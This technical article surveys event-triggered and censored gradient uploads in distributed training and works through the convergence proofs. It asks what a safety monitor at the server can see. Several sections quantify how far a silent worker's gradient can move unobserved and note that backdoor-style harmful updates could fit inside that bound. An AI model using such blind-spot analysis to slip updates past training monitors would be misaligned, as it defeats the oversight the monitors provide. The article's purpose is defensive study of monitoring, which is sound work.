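# Event-Triggered Communication in Distributed Training and What a Safety Monitor at the Aggregator Can See

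## What workers send during training, and why some uploads are skipped

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, holds a share of the training data and computes how the model should change to fit that share better. A central process, called the server or aggregator, combines the workers' updates and changes the model. With event-triggered communication, a worker sends an update only when the update differs enough from the last one it sent. Otherwise, the server reuses the old one. This can greatly reduce traffic, but it leaves fewer incoming updates for a safety monitor, a program at the server that inspects them for signs of harmful training.

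### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss a little, and training repeats this step many thousands of times. The size of a gradient $g$ is its norm $\|g\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance between two gradients is the norm of their difference, and most rules for skipping uploads compare such a distance with a threshold.

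With $M$ workers the total loss is a sum of $M$ local losses, one for each share of the data. Chen, Giannakis and colleagues (2018), in *LAG*, set out the standard round. The server broadcasts the current model $\theta^k$, every worker computes the gradient of its local loss at that model and uploads it, and the server waits for all of them before it takes the step

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla L_m(\theta^k),$$

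where $\alpha$ is the step size. The training data stay with the workers, for reasons of bandwidth and privacy. Whatever the server learns about a worker's data, it learns from the uploads.

A worker rarely computes the gradient over all its data. It draws a small random sample, a mini-batch of $B$ examples, and averages their gradients. The average is right in expectation but has a random error, called mini-batch noise. *Communication-Censored Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard fact that the variance of this noise is $1/B$ of the variance for a single example. The noise complicates any rule based on distance. If one example's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, summed over all entries, then two independent mini-batch gradients computed at the same model are an expected squared distance of $2\sigma^2/B$ apart. The worker's gradient therefore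 changes from round to round even when the model and data stay the same, and the worker must quadruple its batch size to halve the typical distance. *LASG* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2020) reports that the skipping rule from 2018 works only with exact gradients and performs poorly with noisy ones.

Some systems use neighbour-to-neighbour training, or gossip, which has no server. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model, exchanges it with the few workers it is directly linked to, and averages what it receives with its own copy. *Event-Triggered Gossip for Distributed Learning* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a threshold to this process. A worker broadcasts its model only when the model has drifted far enough from the last copy it broadcast, and its neighbours reuse that copy until then. Workers sent 69.4% fewer messages when training on MNIST and 71.6% fewer on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy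 fell by under 1%. Both are small image-classification datasets, so the figures are weak evidence about large language models. The lack of a server matters more for monitoring, because the messages don't all pass through one place. Inspection would have to happen at each worker or on copies that the workers forward somewhere.

### The cost of sending one gradient

Take a model with 72 billion parameters and store each entry of the gradient in 2 bytes. One gradient then occupies

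$$72 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 144 \text{ GB} = 1{,}152 \text{ gigabits},$$

and a link that carries 1 gigabit per second (1 Gb/s) needs 1,152 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to move it. That is one upload by one worker for one training step, on a link that does nothing else.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 graphics processors. At the assumed upload limit of 110 megabits per second, sending the full gradient would take about 2.9 hours. Participants completed 30 training steps in 20 minutes, so a full upload after every step would have meant 40 seconds of computing followed by almost three hours of waiting. Instead, participants uploaded once every 30 steps and compressed what they sent by a factor of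 more than 146. Communication then took about 70 seconds per round, and the processors spent roughly 94.5% of the time computing.

Compression makes each message smaller, and taking several steps between uploads makes messages less frequent on a fixed schedule. Event-triggered communication also makes messages less frequent, but whether a worker uploads depends on what it has just computed. The original argument for it differed slightly from the one above. Chen and colleagues had small messages in mind, for which setting up and queueing a transmission takes longer than sending the bits, so they counted communication rounds rather than bytes. At 144 GB, sending the bits takes most of the time. Skipping an upload avoids both delays, so the method should still help at this scale, at least in theory.

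### Sending when a signal has moved

The idea is much older than distributed training. Andrén's *A Brief History of Event-Based Control* traces it to 1959, when P. H. Ellis, a research engineer at Sperry, argued that a control system does better to transmit a new value when the data have changed by a given increment than to sample its measurements at regular intervals. Engineers in the 1960s and 1970s built accelerometers and gyroscopes on related principles. Regular sampling still became the norm, largely because the mathematics is much easier. A linear system sampled at equal intervals obeys difference equations with constant coefficients.

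Interest returned in 1999. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Bernhardsson and Åström, 1999) studies a very simple problem, in which a controller has to keep a randomly drifting quantity near zero. The event-based controller waits until the quantity reaches $+d$ or $-d$, then resets it to zero. The average wait is $d^2$ and the variance of the quantity is $d^2/6$. The best conventional controller, which acts at regular intervals of length $h$, leaves a variance of $(3+\sqrt{3})h/6$. When $h = d^2$, both controllers act equally often on average, and the conventional controller's variance is $3+\sqrt{3}$, or about 4.7, times as large. It would have to sample 4.7 times as often to match the event-based controller. This comparison favors event-based sampling a little, because only the event-based controller can reset the quantity instantly. If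 both can, the ratio is 3.

Andrén counted 516 publications on the subject for the 1990s, 1,720 for the following decade and 4,650 from 2010 to the time of the count. The literature is hard to search because the same idea goes by many names. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) lists event-based sampling, adaptive sampling, Lebesgue sampling, send-on-delta and minimum attention control, among others. The paper is about the later step from one decision-maker to a network of agents. Each agent must use only local information to decide when to transmit, which makes it harder to find a rule that guarantees something about the whole system. A worker in distributed training is in the same position because it knows only its own gradient.

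*Send-On-Delta Concept* (Miskowicz, 2006) describes the simplest version, in which a sensor reports when its reading differs from its last report by a fixed amount $\Delta$, for instance 1°C. The aim was to save battery power, since sending one bit 100 metres takes a wireless sensor as much energy as executing some 3,000 instructions. On one test signal, send-on-delta needed 7 samples to match the resolution that regular sampling achieved with 59. Regular sampling has to be fast enough for the steepest part of the signal, while the send-on-delta rate is at most the average slope divided by $\Delta$. The paper derives from this a guaranteed saving equal to the ratio of the steepest slope to the average slope, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The saving is large for a signal that stays flat apart from occasional jumps, and small for one that keeps changing. Mini-batch noise makes gradients more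 like the second kind.

Control theorists do not have to pick the threshold by hand. Nowzari and colleagues give a recipe in the style of Paulo Tabuada's work from 2007. It starts from a controller $k$ that works when it always has the current state $x$ of the system, together with a Lyapunov function $V$, a quantity whose steady decrease proves that the system is heading for its target. The controller now has to work from the last transmitted state $\hat{x}$ instead. If $F$ describes how the system responds to its control input, the rate of change of $V$ obeys

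$$\dot V \le \nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,k(x)) + G(x)\,\|\hat{x}-x\|.$$

The first term on the right is the negative term from before. The second term, in which $G(x)$ is a nonnegative factor, comes from using outdated information and grows with the distance between the last reported value and the current true value. The sensor transmits when the second term becomes as large in magnitude as the first, and this resets the distance to zero. The rule therefore tolerates as much error as the goal allows at that moment. The lazily aggregated gradient rule of 2018 follows similar reasoning, with a guaranteed decrease in the training loss as its goal.

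### Sending when a measurement is evidence

Detection theory arrived at silence by another road. Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom (1993), in *A Low Communication Rate Scheme for Distributed Detection*, considered sensors that keep testing a large number of resolution cells for a target. Most cells are empty, and obviously so, and reporting each of them wastes bandwidth as well as the attention of the fusion centre, the unit that collects the reports and decides. In *Censoring sensors* (1996) the same authors worked out which readings to send when the sensors may transmit only so often. The answer rests on the likelihood ratio

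$$\ell(x) = \frac{f(x \mid H_1)}{f(x \mid H_0)},$$

which compares how probable a reading $x$ is if a target is present ($H_1$) with how probable it is if everything is normal ($H_0$). For sensors whose errors are independent, the best policy is to stay silent when the ratio falls inside one particular interval and to transmit otherwise. He and Varshney (2015), in *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection*, put it in terms of information: under a limit on the rate, only the extreme ratios, the very "informative" ones, go out.

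Control engineers use the same word in a different sense, and a small example shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose a sensor reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a Gaussian random error of variance 1. Both normally average zero, but when a target is present, $x_2$ averages 3. The likelihood ratio is $e^{3x_2-4.5}$, which does not depend on $x_1$. One such sensor follows send-on-delta with a threshold distance of 1, and another transmits when the likelihood ratio exceeds 20.

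| Last report → new reading | Distance moved | Likelihood ratio | Send-on-delta | Censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (5, 0) | 5 | 0.01, unchanged | sends | silent |
| (0, 2) → (0, 2.9) | 0.9 | from 4.5 to 67 | silent | sends |
| (0, 4) → (0, 4) | 0 | 1,800, unchanged | silent | sends |

In control research, a message is informative if it would correct the receiver's estimate of the signal. *Event-based State Estimation* (Trimpe, 2017) lists triggers that compare a reading with the last one sent, compare it with a prediction from a model of the process, or measure the relative entropy between the receiver's probability distributions before and after the message. In detection research, a message is informative if it helps decide between two hypotheses, which someone must specify beforehand.

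Work on distributed training has mostly treated event-triggered control and communication censoring as the same thing. Li and colleagues present them as two names for cutting off "less informative" messages, and their method withholds a gradient when it is close to the last one sent. That test comes from control, although the vocabulary comes from detection. Conflating the two does no harm when the only aim is to train the model with little communication, but it becomes a problem when someone at the server is trying to detect something.

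### What a monitor at the server is for

Since the data stay with the workers, uploads are the natural place to look for trouble. Lidin and colleagues inspected uploads in their training run, though for quality rather than safety. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so a validator program, Gauntlet, read the uploads from cloud storage and scored them. It measured the loss on a small batch of data before and after applying a participant's update. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data, which helps expose participants who copy someone else's work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them were included in the model.

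A safety monitor would sit in the same place but look for other problems, such as updates that train the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, or training towards a capability that the organisers have ruled out. It would also rely on uploads, so it would have nothing new to test when a worker sends nothing. The worker may be silent because its gradient has barely changed, because it has crashed, or because it is Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything or nothing, through fault or intent.

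Such a scheme raises three separate questions. The first is whether training still converges when the server uses old gradients in place of the skipped uploads. Most research on skipped uploads addresses this question, and the answer depends on the combined error of all the workers, so one worker's outdated gradient may matter very little.

A server can learn something about a worker's gradient even when the worker skips an upload. Trimpe (2015), in *Distributed Event-based State Estimation*, points out that a missing message from a sensor is informative, because under send-on-delta it means that the current reading lies within a known range of the last one sent. By the same reasoning, an honest worker's unsent gradient lies within a ball around its last upload.

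A small ball helps convergence, but safety monitoring depends on whether a harmful update could fit inside it. In the example above, the move from (0, 2) to (0, 2.9) stays within a ball of radius 1, yet the evidence for a target grows fifteenfold.

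## Choosing the rule that decides when a worker uploads

The size of that ball depends on the trigger rule, the test that decides whether a worker uploads in a given round. When a worker stays silent, the server reuses the last gradient it uploaded, called its stale gradient. A rule's silence radius is the largest distance it allows between a silent worker's current gradient and its stale gradient. Rules differ mainly in where the threshold comes from and in whether the worker or the server runs the test.

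### Lazily aggregated gradient

The lazily aggregated gradient rule (LAG) of Chen and colleagues starts from ordinary gradient descent, with each worker's gradient split into its value in the previous round and a correction:

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \alpha\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla L_m(\theta^{k-1}) - \alpha\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\nabla L_m(\theta^k) - \nabla L_m(\theta^{k-1})\right).$$

This is the same step as before, since the terms at $\theta^{k-1}$ cancel. But the server already has the first sum from the previous round, so the workers only need to upload the corrections. If one worker's correction is tiny, the server can omit it.

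After a few skipped rounds, a worker's last upload may be quite old. Let $\hat\theta_m$ be the model at which worker $m$ computed the last gradient it uploaded. When the worker uploads again, it sends the difference

$$\delta_m = \nabla L_m(\theta^k) - \nabla L_m(\hat\theta_m),$$

and the server adds all the differences it receives to a running total, which it uses as the gradient. The resulting step equals a true gradient step except that $\delta_m$ is missing for every silent worker.

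Chen and colleagues choose the threshold so that each upload buys at least as much progress as in ordinary gradient descent. Let $g$ be the true total gradient and $e$ the sum of the missing differences. With a standard step size, ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|g\|^2$ and costs $M$ uploads. If $S$ workers stay silent, LAG lowers it by at least $\frac{\alpha}{2}(\|g\|^2 - \|e\|^2)$ and costs $M-S$ uploads. Progress per upload is therefore at least as good whenever

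$$\|e\|^2 \le \frac{S}{M}\|g\|^2.$$

It is enough for every silent worker to satisfy $\|\delta_m\| \le \|g\|/M$, because the norm of the sum of the missing differences is then at most $S\|g\|/M$, and $(S/M)^2 \le S/M$.

Unfortunately, no worker knows $\|g\|$, which depends on everyone's gradients. Workers do receive the new model in each round, however, and each change in the model is $\alpha$ times the total that the server used. The final rule substitutes recent model changes for the unknown gradient. Worker $m$ stays silent if

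$$\|\delta_m\|^2 \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2M^2}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\xi_d\,\|\theta^{k+1-d}-\theta^{k-d}\|^2.$$

In the experiments $D$ was 10 and each weight $\xi_d$ was $1/10$, so the right-hand side is the average squared norm of the last ten aggregate gradients, divided by $M^2$. The silence radius is the square root of the right-hand side. It depends only on models the server sent out, so the server can compute it as easily as the workers can.

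### Testing at the worker or at the server

The worker-side test reduces only uploads. The server still has to send the model to every worker, and every worker still has to compute its gradient, even in the many rounds when it doesn't upload. Each worker also has to store the last gradient it uploaded.

Chen and colleagues offer a second version in which the server runs the test. It needs a smoothness constant $L_m$ for each worker, a number such that the worker's gradient never changes by more than $L_m$ times the distance the model has moved. The server leaves worker $m$ alone if

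$$L_m^2\,\|\hat\theta_m-\theta^k\|^2 \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2M^2}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\xi_d\,\|\theta^{k+1-d}-\theta^{k-d}\|^2.$$

Workers that pass this test receive no model and compute no gradient in that round, which also saves computing time and download traffic. But the server has to store the model each worker used for its last upload, and someone has to estimate the smoothness constants. This is easy for linear regression, but for a deep network it is hard to get a value that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

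The server-side test skips fewer uploads because it uses the largest gradient change that the smoothness constant allows. Suppose a worker has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(100x^2+y^2)$, whose gradient is $(100x, y)$ and whose smoothness constant is 100. If the model moves by 0.05 in the $y$ direction, the gradient changes by only 0.05. The server can measure how far the model moved but not how much the gradient changed, so it uses the upper bound of $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. With a silence radius of 1, the worker-side test would skip this upload and the server-side test would request it. The worker-side test also skips every upload that the server-side test skips.

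With nine workers, linear regression took 412 uploads under the worker-side test and 1,756 under the server-side test to reach the same accuracy. Logistic regression took 584 and 14,423, respectively. The setup favored the server-side test, because its weights $\xi_d$ were ten times as large.

Two details of LAG matter when attaching a monitor. The first is that the server keeps only the running total, and workers upload gradient differences rather than gradients. To know a worker's stale gradient, the monitor has to add up all of that worker's uploads and store the result. For the 72-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, this takes 144 GB per worker, or about 1.3 TB for nine workers.

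The other is that some workers upload much less often than others. Chen and colleagues prove that workers with small smoothness constants, whose loss is close to linear and whose gradient therefore hardly changes as the model moves, upload rarely. Suppose there are nine workers, the weights are those from the experiments, and the step size is one over the total loss's smoothness constant. A worker whose own constant is at most 1/90 of the constant for the total loss then uploads no more than once in 11 rounds on average. A monitor would receive the fewest uploads from the same few workers throughout training.

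### Making room for mini-batch noise

Under LAG, mini-batch noise alone can trigger uploads. The communication-censored rule (CSGD) of Li and colleagues adds a term to the threshold to absorb this. A worker stays silent if the squared distance between its new mini-batch gradient and the last one it uploaded is at most

$$\tau^k = \frac{w A^k+\sigma^k}{M^2},$$

where $A^k$ is the average squared norm of the aggregate gradients that the server used in the last $D$ rounds, $w$ is a weight and $\sigma^k$ is the allowance for noise. The server computes $\tau^k$ and broadcasts it together with the model. Workers upload whole gradients here, which spares a monitor the bookkeeping that LAG requires.

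The allowance has to shrink, but noise soon triggers uploads again if it shrinks faster than the noise, and the server keeps using inaccurate gradients for a long time if it shrinks too slowly. Li and colleagues therefore let $\sigma^k$ fall by a constant factor per round and let the batch size grow by a slightly larger factor, so that the noise falls faster than the allowance. With a large enough first batch and a small enough step size, each worker then uploads at most once in any $D$ consecutive rounds, with high probability. They set $w = 1/60$ to make the proofs work and used $D = 10$ in the experiments.

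They also ran the LAG test on noisy gradients, with the same $w$ and no noise allowance. It saved almost no communication on a least-squares problem or when they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. On a logistic regression it eventually saved about a third. CSGD needed less communication than LAG or ordinary training in all of these tests, though it took slightly more rounds in some of them. So the noise allowance accounts for most of the savings, at least for neural networks.

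### One round with nine workers

Suppose that nine workers train together and that the aggregate gradient has had a norm of 9 in each of the last ten rounds. The average squared norm is 81, and $M^2$ is also 81. LAG with the weights from its experiments has a silence radius of

$$r_{\text{LAG}}=\sqrt{\frac{81}{81}}=1.0,$$

while CSGD with $w=1/60$ and no noise allowance has

$$r_{\text{CSGD}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{81}\cdot\frac{81}{60}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{60}}\approx 0.129.$$

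A worker whose gradient has moved by 0.5 since its last upload stays silent under LAG and uploads under CSGD.

A radius of 1.0 can be large or small relative to the individual gradients, depending on their directions. If all nine gradients are identical, each has a norm of 1, so under LAG a worker's gradient could vanish or double without causing an upload. If they are equally long and perpendicular to each other, each has a norm of 3, and the radius is a third of that. Under CSGD, the radius is 13% of each gradient's norm in the first case and 4% in the second. The workers' errors can also add up. If all nine are silent and each gradient has moved by the full radius in the same direction, the server's total is off by 9 under LAG, which is as large as the aggregate gradient, and by 1.16 under CSGD.

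These figures make CSGD look much stricter than it was in practice, because they leave out the noise allowance. In the ResNet-18 experiment there were ten workers and the allowance started at 1,720. It alone permitted a radius of

$$\sqrt{1720/100}\approx 4.1.$$

The other term would have contributed as much only if the aggregate gradient had a norm above 300. By round 40,000, the schedule reduces the radius from the allowance to about 0.8. The batch size stopped growing shortly after round 14,000, when it reached its cap of 64. After that, the allowance kept shrinking but batch growth no longer reduced the noise in each gradient, so I expect noise to trigger more and more uploads.

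### Other ways to set the threshold

Richtárik, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *3PC*, simplified LAG. Their worker compares the distance to its last upload with the change in its own gradient since the previous round, and it uploads if

$$\|\nabla L_m(\theta^{k+1})-\hat g_m\|^2>\zeta\,\|\nabla L_m(\theta^{k+1})-\nabla L_m(\theta^k)\|^2,$$

where $\hat g_m$ is the stale gradient. There is a single number $\zeta$ to choose, with no history, no weights and no count of workers, and the convergence proof is much shorter. In the round after an upload the two distances are equal, so a value of $\zeta$ below 1 never skips anything. With $\zeta=25$, a gradient that moves steadily in one direction stays unsent for five rounds and goes out in the sixth.

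The drawback for a monitor is that the threshold depends on a gradient change that only the worker knows. If one worker's gradient has just changed by 0.1 and another's by 0.4, their silence radii with $\zeta=25$ are 0.5 and 2.0, but the server cannot compute either one. Richtárik and colleagues note that their theory also works with a threshold proportional to the squared change in the model, which the server does know. That version is nearly as simple and seems the better choice wherever someone inspects the uploads. They also point out that no theory predicts how often workers will skip. The limits proved for LAG and CSGD hold only under particular conditions on the losses, the batches or the step size.

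*Communication-Efficient Federated Learning Using Censored Heavy Ball Descent* (Chen, Blum and Sadler, 2022) uses a threshold of this second kind. A worker skips its upload if the squared change in its gradient is at most $\varepsilon_1$ times the square of the last model step. The server adds momentum, so each step repeats part of the previous one. This smooths the model's path and leaves fewer changes to report. Under some conditions, the rule eliminates at least half of all uploads without slowing the guaranteed rate of convergence. Because the threshold depends on one step rather than an average of ten, a single unusually large step raises it for every worker in the next round.

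A designer can also fix the thresholds before training starts. *Communication-Censored Linearized ADMM for Decentralized Consensus Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does this in COLA, a method for networks without a server. It uses the schedule $\tau^k=\alpha\beta^k$, where $\alpha$ is now the starting threshold and not a step size. In one experiment $\alpha$ was 0.7 and $\beta$ was 0.94, so the threshold halved about every 11 rounds. Everyone knows the thresholds in advance, and no participant can influence them. But the designer has to guess how fast training will go. The model cannot settle faster than the threshold shrinks, so a threshold that stays too large adds rounds, and these can use more messages than skipping saved.

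In their gossip experiments, Zhai and colleagues kept the threshold constant at a small fraction of the initial model's norm. This is simpler still, but their analysis shows that a constant threshold leaves a lasting error that a suitably shrinking one avoids.

Some layers of a network change much faster than others, so *EventGraD* (Ghosh, Aquino and Gupta, 2021) gives each block of parameters its own threshold instead of using one for the whole network. A block holds the weights or biases of one part of the network, and ResNet-18 has 86 of them. When a processor sends a block to its neighbors, it calculates how much the block's norm has changed per round since it last sent that block, and multiplies this by a horizon $h$ to get the next threshold. Blocks that change slowly get lower thresholds, so they are still sent now and then. With $h=1$, the value in the experiments, a block whose norm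 changes at a constant rate is sent every round, so the savings come from blocks whose norm starts to change more slowly or reverses direction.

EventGraD complicates inspection in two ways. Since the blocks travel separately, a neighbor holds blocks from different rounds, which may never have existed together as one model. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the trigger as a change in a block's norm, which is a weaker test than a change in the block. A block that goes from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$ has moved by 1.4, but its norm is 5 both times. Taken literally, the test would miss this move, and an unsent block could be almost anywhere at the same distance from zero. The convergence proof relies on a bound on how far the block has moved, so implementations should test that instead.

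### Letting the server forecast who can be skipped

In *FedSkipTwin* (Commey, Abbad and colleagues, 2025), the server decides which workers to skip before they have computed anything. It has a small neural network for each worker, which forecasts the norm of the worker's next update from the norms of its earlier ones. The server runs each forecast several times with random parts of the network switched off, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. It skips a worker only if the forecast and the uncertainty are both below their thresholds, which were each set to 0.001. A skipped worker doesn't train in that round, which saves computing time as well as traffic. The server averages the other workers' updates without reusing an old one from the skipped worker.

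LAG skips an update that resembles the previous one, even if both are large, whereas FedSkipTwin skips an update that it predicts will be small, even if it would point in a new direction. FedSkipTwin also has no silence radius. The server-side version of LAG relies on a worst-case bound, but FedSkipTwin relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. The server won't detect the error, because the skipped worker never computes the update that would reveal it.

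### How many uploads the rules have saved

| Rule | Test | Without skipping | With skipping | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAG, worker-side | Linear regression, 9 workers | 5,283 uploads | 412 | 92.2% |
| LAG, worker-side | Logistic regression, 9 workers | 33,309 uploads | 584 | 98.2% |
| LAG, server-side | Linear regression, 9 workers | 5,283 uploads | 1,756 | 66.8% |
| LAG, server-side | Logistic regression, 9 workers | 33,309 uploads | 14,423 | 56.7% |
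| COLA | Least squares, 50 nodes | All messages | About half to two thirds | About a third to a half |
| EventGraD | CIFAR-10, 4 to 32 processors | All messages | 43–46% | 54–57% |
| Event-triggered gossip | Fashion-MNIST, 20 devices | 39,900 transmissions | 11,328 | 71.61% |
| FedSkipTwin | UCI-HAR, 10 workers | 135.45 MB | 114.46 MB | 15.5% |
| FedSkipTwin | MNIST, 10 workers | 408.80 MB | 359.75 MB | 12.0% |

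The percentages are not directly comparable. LAG and COLA count the messages needed to reach a given accuracy, including those sent in any extra rounds. The other three count messages over a fixed length of training and report accuracy separately.

LAG's figures are the most impressive but probably the least transferable. Chen and colleagues built each regression from three small public datasets, split each dataset among three workers, and trained until the loss was within $10^{-8}$ of its minimum. Exact gradients change smoothly on the way to such a precise answer, which suits a rule that skips small changes. Large language model training has noisy gradients and stops long before that point. The largest LAG experiment used 2,000 samples with 4,837 features each, and all the experiments ran on one desktop computer.

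In the logistic regression, ordinary gradient descent needed 33,309 uploads from nine workers, or 3,701 rounds. If LAG took about as many rounds with its 584 uploads, no worker uploaded anything in at least 84% of them, and a monitor at the server would have had nothing new to inspect in those rounds.

The gossip experiment is more useful for comparing a trigger with simpler ways of sending less. Its 20 devices shared 10,000 training images, each device held images from a single class, and the network had only about 22,000 parameters. On MNIST, event-triggered gossip reached 91.35% accuracy with 12,230 transmissions. Sending at random half the time reached 91.34% but took 19,904 transmissions. Exchanging models every fifth round reached only 84.5% with 7,980 transmissions, while a higher trigger threshold reached 87.1% with 5,853. A random or regular schedule would suit a monitor better,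 since a worker could not skip sending just because its model had barely changed. In this small test, however, replacing the trigger with random sending would have increased traffic by about 60%.

Ghosh and colleagues measured EventGraD's savings on a more realistic network. They describe the savings as around 60%, but they measured 54 to 57%. Accuracy after 20 passes through the data stayed within a percentage point of normal training. When they also sent only the largest tenth of the entries in each block, communication fell to about 7.5% of the original, and accuracy was one to two points below normal training. Skipping and compression can evidently work together. Richtárik and colleagues found the same on a small classification problem with 20 workers, where the setting that needed the least communication combined the two.

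FedSkipTwin saved much less communication, but its baseline already communicated less because workers made three passes over their data between uploads. Its different rule may explain the smaller saving just as well. The experiments lasted 20 rounds with 10 workers, so the average skip rates of 14.8% and 11.4% on the two datasets come to only about 30 and 23 skipped updates. Accuracy rose by 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points, but these gains are too small to support much of a conclusion with so few skipped updates.

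ResNet-18, the largest network in any of these tests, has roughly 11 million parameters. A 72-billion-parameter language model is more than 6,000 times as large. *EDGC* (2025) tests a related idea at a larger scale, adjusting how strongly it compresses gradients while training language models. It sets the compression by estimating the gradients' entropy, a measure of how much information they contain, from a small sample. Compared with training without compression and with two existing compression methods, it reduced communication delays by up to 46% and total training time by up to 16%. Training time fell by less because communication takes up only part of it, which limits how much time even a large cut in communication can save. EDGC changes the size of messages but not whether a worker sends them, so it doesn't show how often a worker would skip an upload when training a language model.

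## Checking that training still converges

When workers don't send updates, the server steps along a gradient that is partly out of date. In the nine-worker example, LAG allowed the error in the total gradient to be as large as the gradient itself, so it isn't obvious that the model improves at all. Several proofs show that training still converges, provided the errors shrink along with the model's steps.

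### How a stale gradient affects one step

The proofs assume that the total loss is smooth, meaning that it has a smoothness constant $\lambda$ like those in LAG's server-side test. Its gradient then never changes by more than $\lambda$ times the distance the model moves. Let $\hat g^k$ be the total gradient that the server uses in round $k$, with some fresh parts and some stale ones, and let $e^k=\hat g^k-\nabla L(\theta^k)$ be its error. In the LAG paper, Chen and colleagues show that the step $\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\alpha\hat g^k$ satisfies

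$$L(\theta^{k+1}) \le L(\theta^k)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta^k)\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|e^k\|^2-\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)\|\theta^{k+1}-\theta^k\|^2.$$

The term with the true gradient is the progress made, and the term with $e^k$ is how much of that progress can be lost by using stale gradients. The last term vanishes at the standard step size $\alpha=1/\lambda$. With a smaller step size, it lowers the bound further, which can offset some of the error. The inequality holds for any error, regardless of its cause.

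If the error is larger than the true gradient, the loss may rise in that round, so a proof based only on the loss would fail.

### Adding recent steps to the loss

LAG's threshold depends on the model's recent steps, so a large error can only follow large steps. Chen and colleagues use this to build a Lyapunov function, the kind of steadily decreasing quantity that control theorists use:

$$V^k = L(\theta^k)-L(\theta^*)+\sum_{d=1}^{D}\beta_d\,\|\theta^{k+1-d}-\theta^{k-d}\|^2,$$

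where $\theta^*$ is the best model and the $\beta_d$ are positive constants. The loss may rise in a bad round, but the sum of recent steps then falls by at least as much.

The argument is easiest to follow with $D=1$. Write $s^k=\theta^k-\theta^{k-1}$ for the latest step and $\xi$ for the only weight in the threshold. However many workers are silent, their errors together satisfy $\|e^k\|^2\le(\xi/\alpha^2)\|s^k\|^2$. Putting this into the inequality for one step and adding $\beta\|s^{k+1}\|^2$ to both sides gives

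$$V^{k+1}\le V^k-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta^k)\|^2-\left(\beta-\frac{\xi}{2\alpha}\right)\|s^k\|^2-\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}-\frac{\lambda}{2}-\beta\right)\|s^{k+1}\|^2.$$

If $\xi\le 1-\alpha\lambda$, some $\beta$ makes both brackets nonnegative. With a longer history, the sum of the weights must be at most $1-\alpha\lambda$. Under this condition, $V$ falls by at least $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta^k)\|^2$ in every round. Since $V$ is never negative, the squared gradient norms have a finite sum, and the smallest one in the first $K$ rounds is at most $2V^1/(\alpha K)$.

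This condition rules out the settings from the LAG experiments, where the worker-side weights add up to exactly 1 and $\alpha=1/\lambda$. So does the explicit choice that Chen and colleagues work out for strongly convex losses, which curve upward at some minimum rate $\mu$ in every direction. With $D$ equal weights $\xi$, they take

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{D\xi}}{\lambda},$$

which leaves no step at all if the weights add up to 1.

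Training can cycle forever even when a worker follows the rule exactly. Suppose there is one worker with the loss $\frac12\theta^2$, so that the gradient is $\theta$ and $\lambda=1$, and let $\alpha=\xi=D=1$. Training starts at $\theta=1$. The worker uploads 1 and the model moves to 0, the minimum. The true gradient is now 0, a distance of 1 from the stale gradient, and the last step also had length 1, so the worker does not upload. The server reuses the old gradient and moves the model to $-1$. There the worker uploads again and the model returns to 0. The worker again does not upload, so the model moves back to 1 and the cycle repeats. With any weight below 1, the worker would upload at 0 and training would stop there.

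The regressions in the LAG experiments converged anyway, so such cycles are probably rare. Under the explicit condition, however, weights that add up to 1/4 halve the step size relative to ordinary gradient descent and double the number of rounds needed to guarantee convergence. LAG then has to skip more than half of all uploads to send fewer in total than ordinary gradient descent.

### The three-point-compressor inequality

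Richtárik and colleagues have a much shorter proof for their simplified LAG rule. It treats skipping as a kind of compression. Let $x$ be a worker's new gradient, $y$ its gradient in the previous round and $h$ the stale gradient at the server. Let $C(x)$ be the vector that the server uses for this worker after the new round. The method is a three-point compressor if there are constants $0<A\le1$ and $B\ge0$ with

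$$\|C(x)-x\|^2\le(1-A)\,\|h-y\|^2+B\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for all $x$, $y$ and $h$. (If the method involves randomness, the left side is an expected value.) The distance $\|h-y\|$ is the error from the previous round, so $1-A$ is the share of the old squared error that can survive. The other term limits how much new error a change in the gradient can add.

The simplified rule satisfies this with $A=1$ and $B=\zeta$, and there are only two cases to check:

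- If the worker uploads, then $C(x)=x$ and the left side is zero.
- If the worker stays silent, then $C(x)=h$. The rule allows silence only when $\|x-h\|^2\le\zeta\|x-y\|^2$, which is the inequality itself.

With $A=1$, no old error carries over into the bound. This is why lazy uploading doesn't need error feedback, a technique in which a worker keeps the unsent part of an update and adds it to later ones. For a compression method that sends only the largest tenth of the entries in each gradient difference, however, the best value of $A$ is about 0.05, so up to 95% of the squared error can persist from one round to the next.

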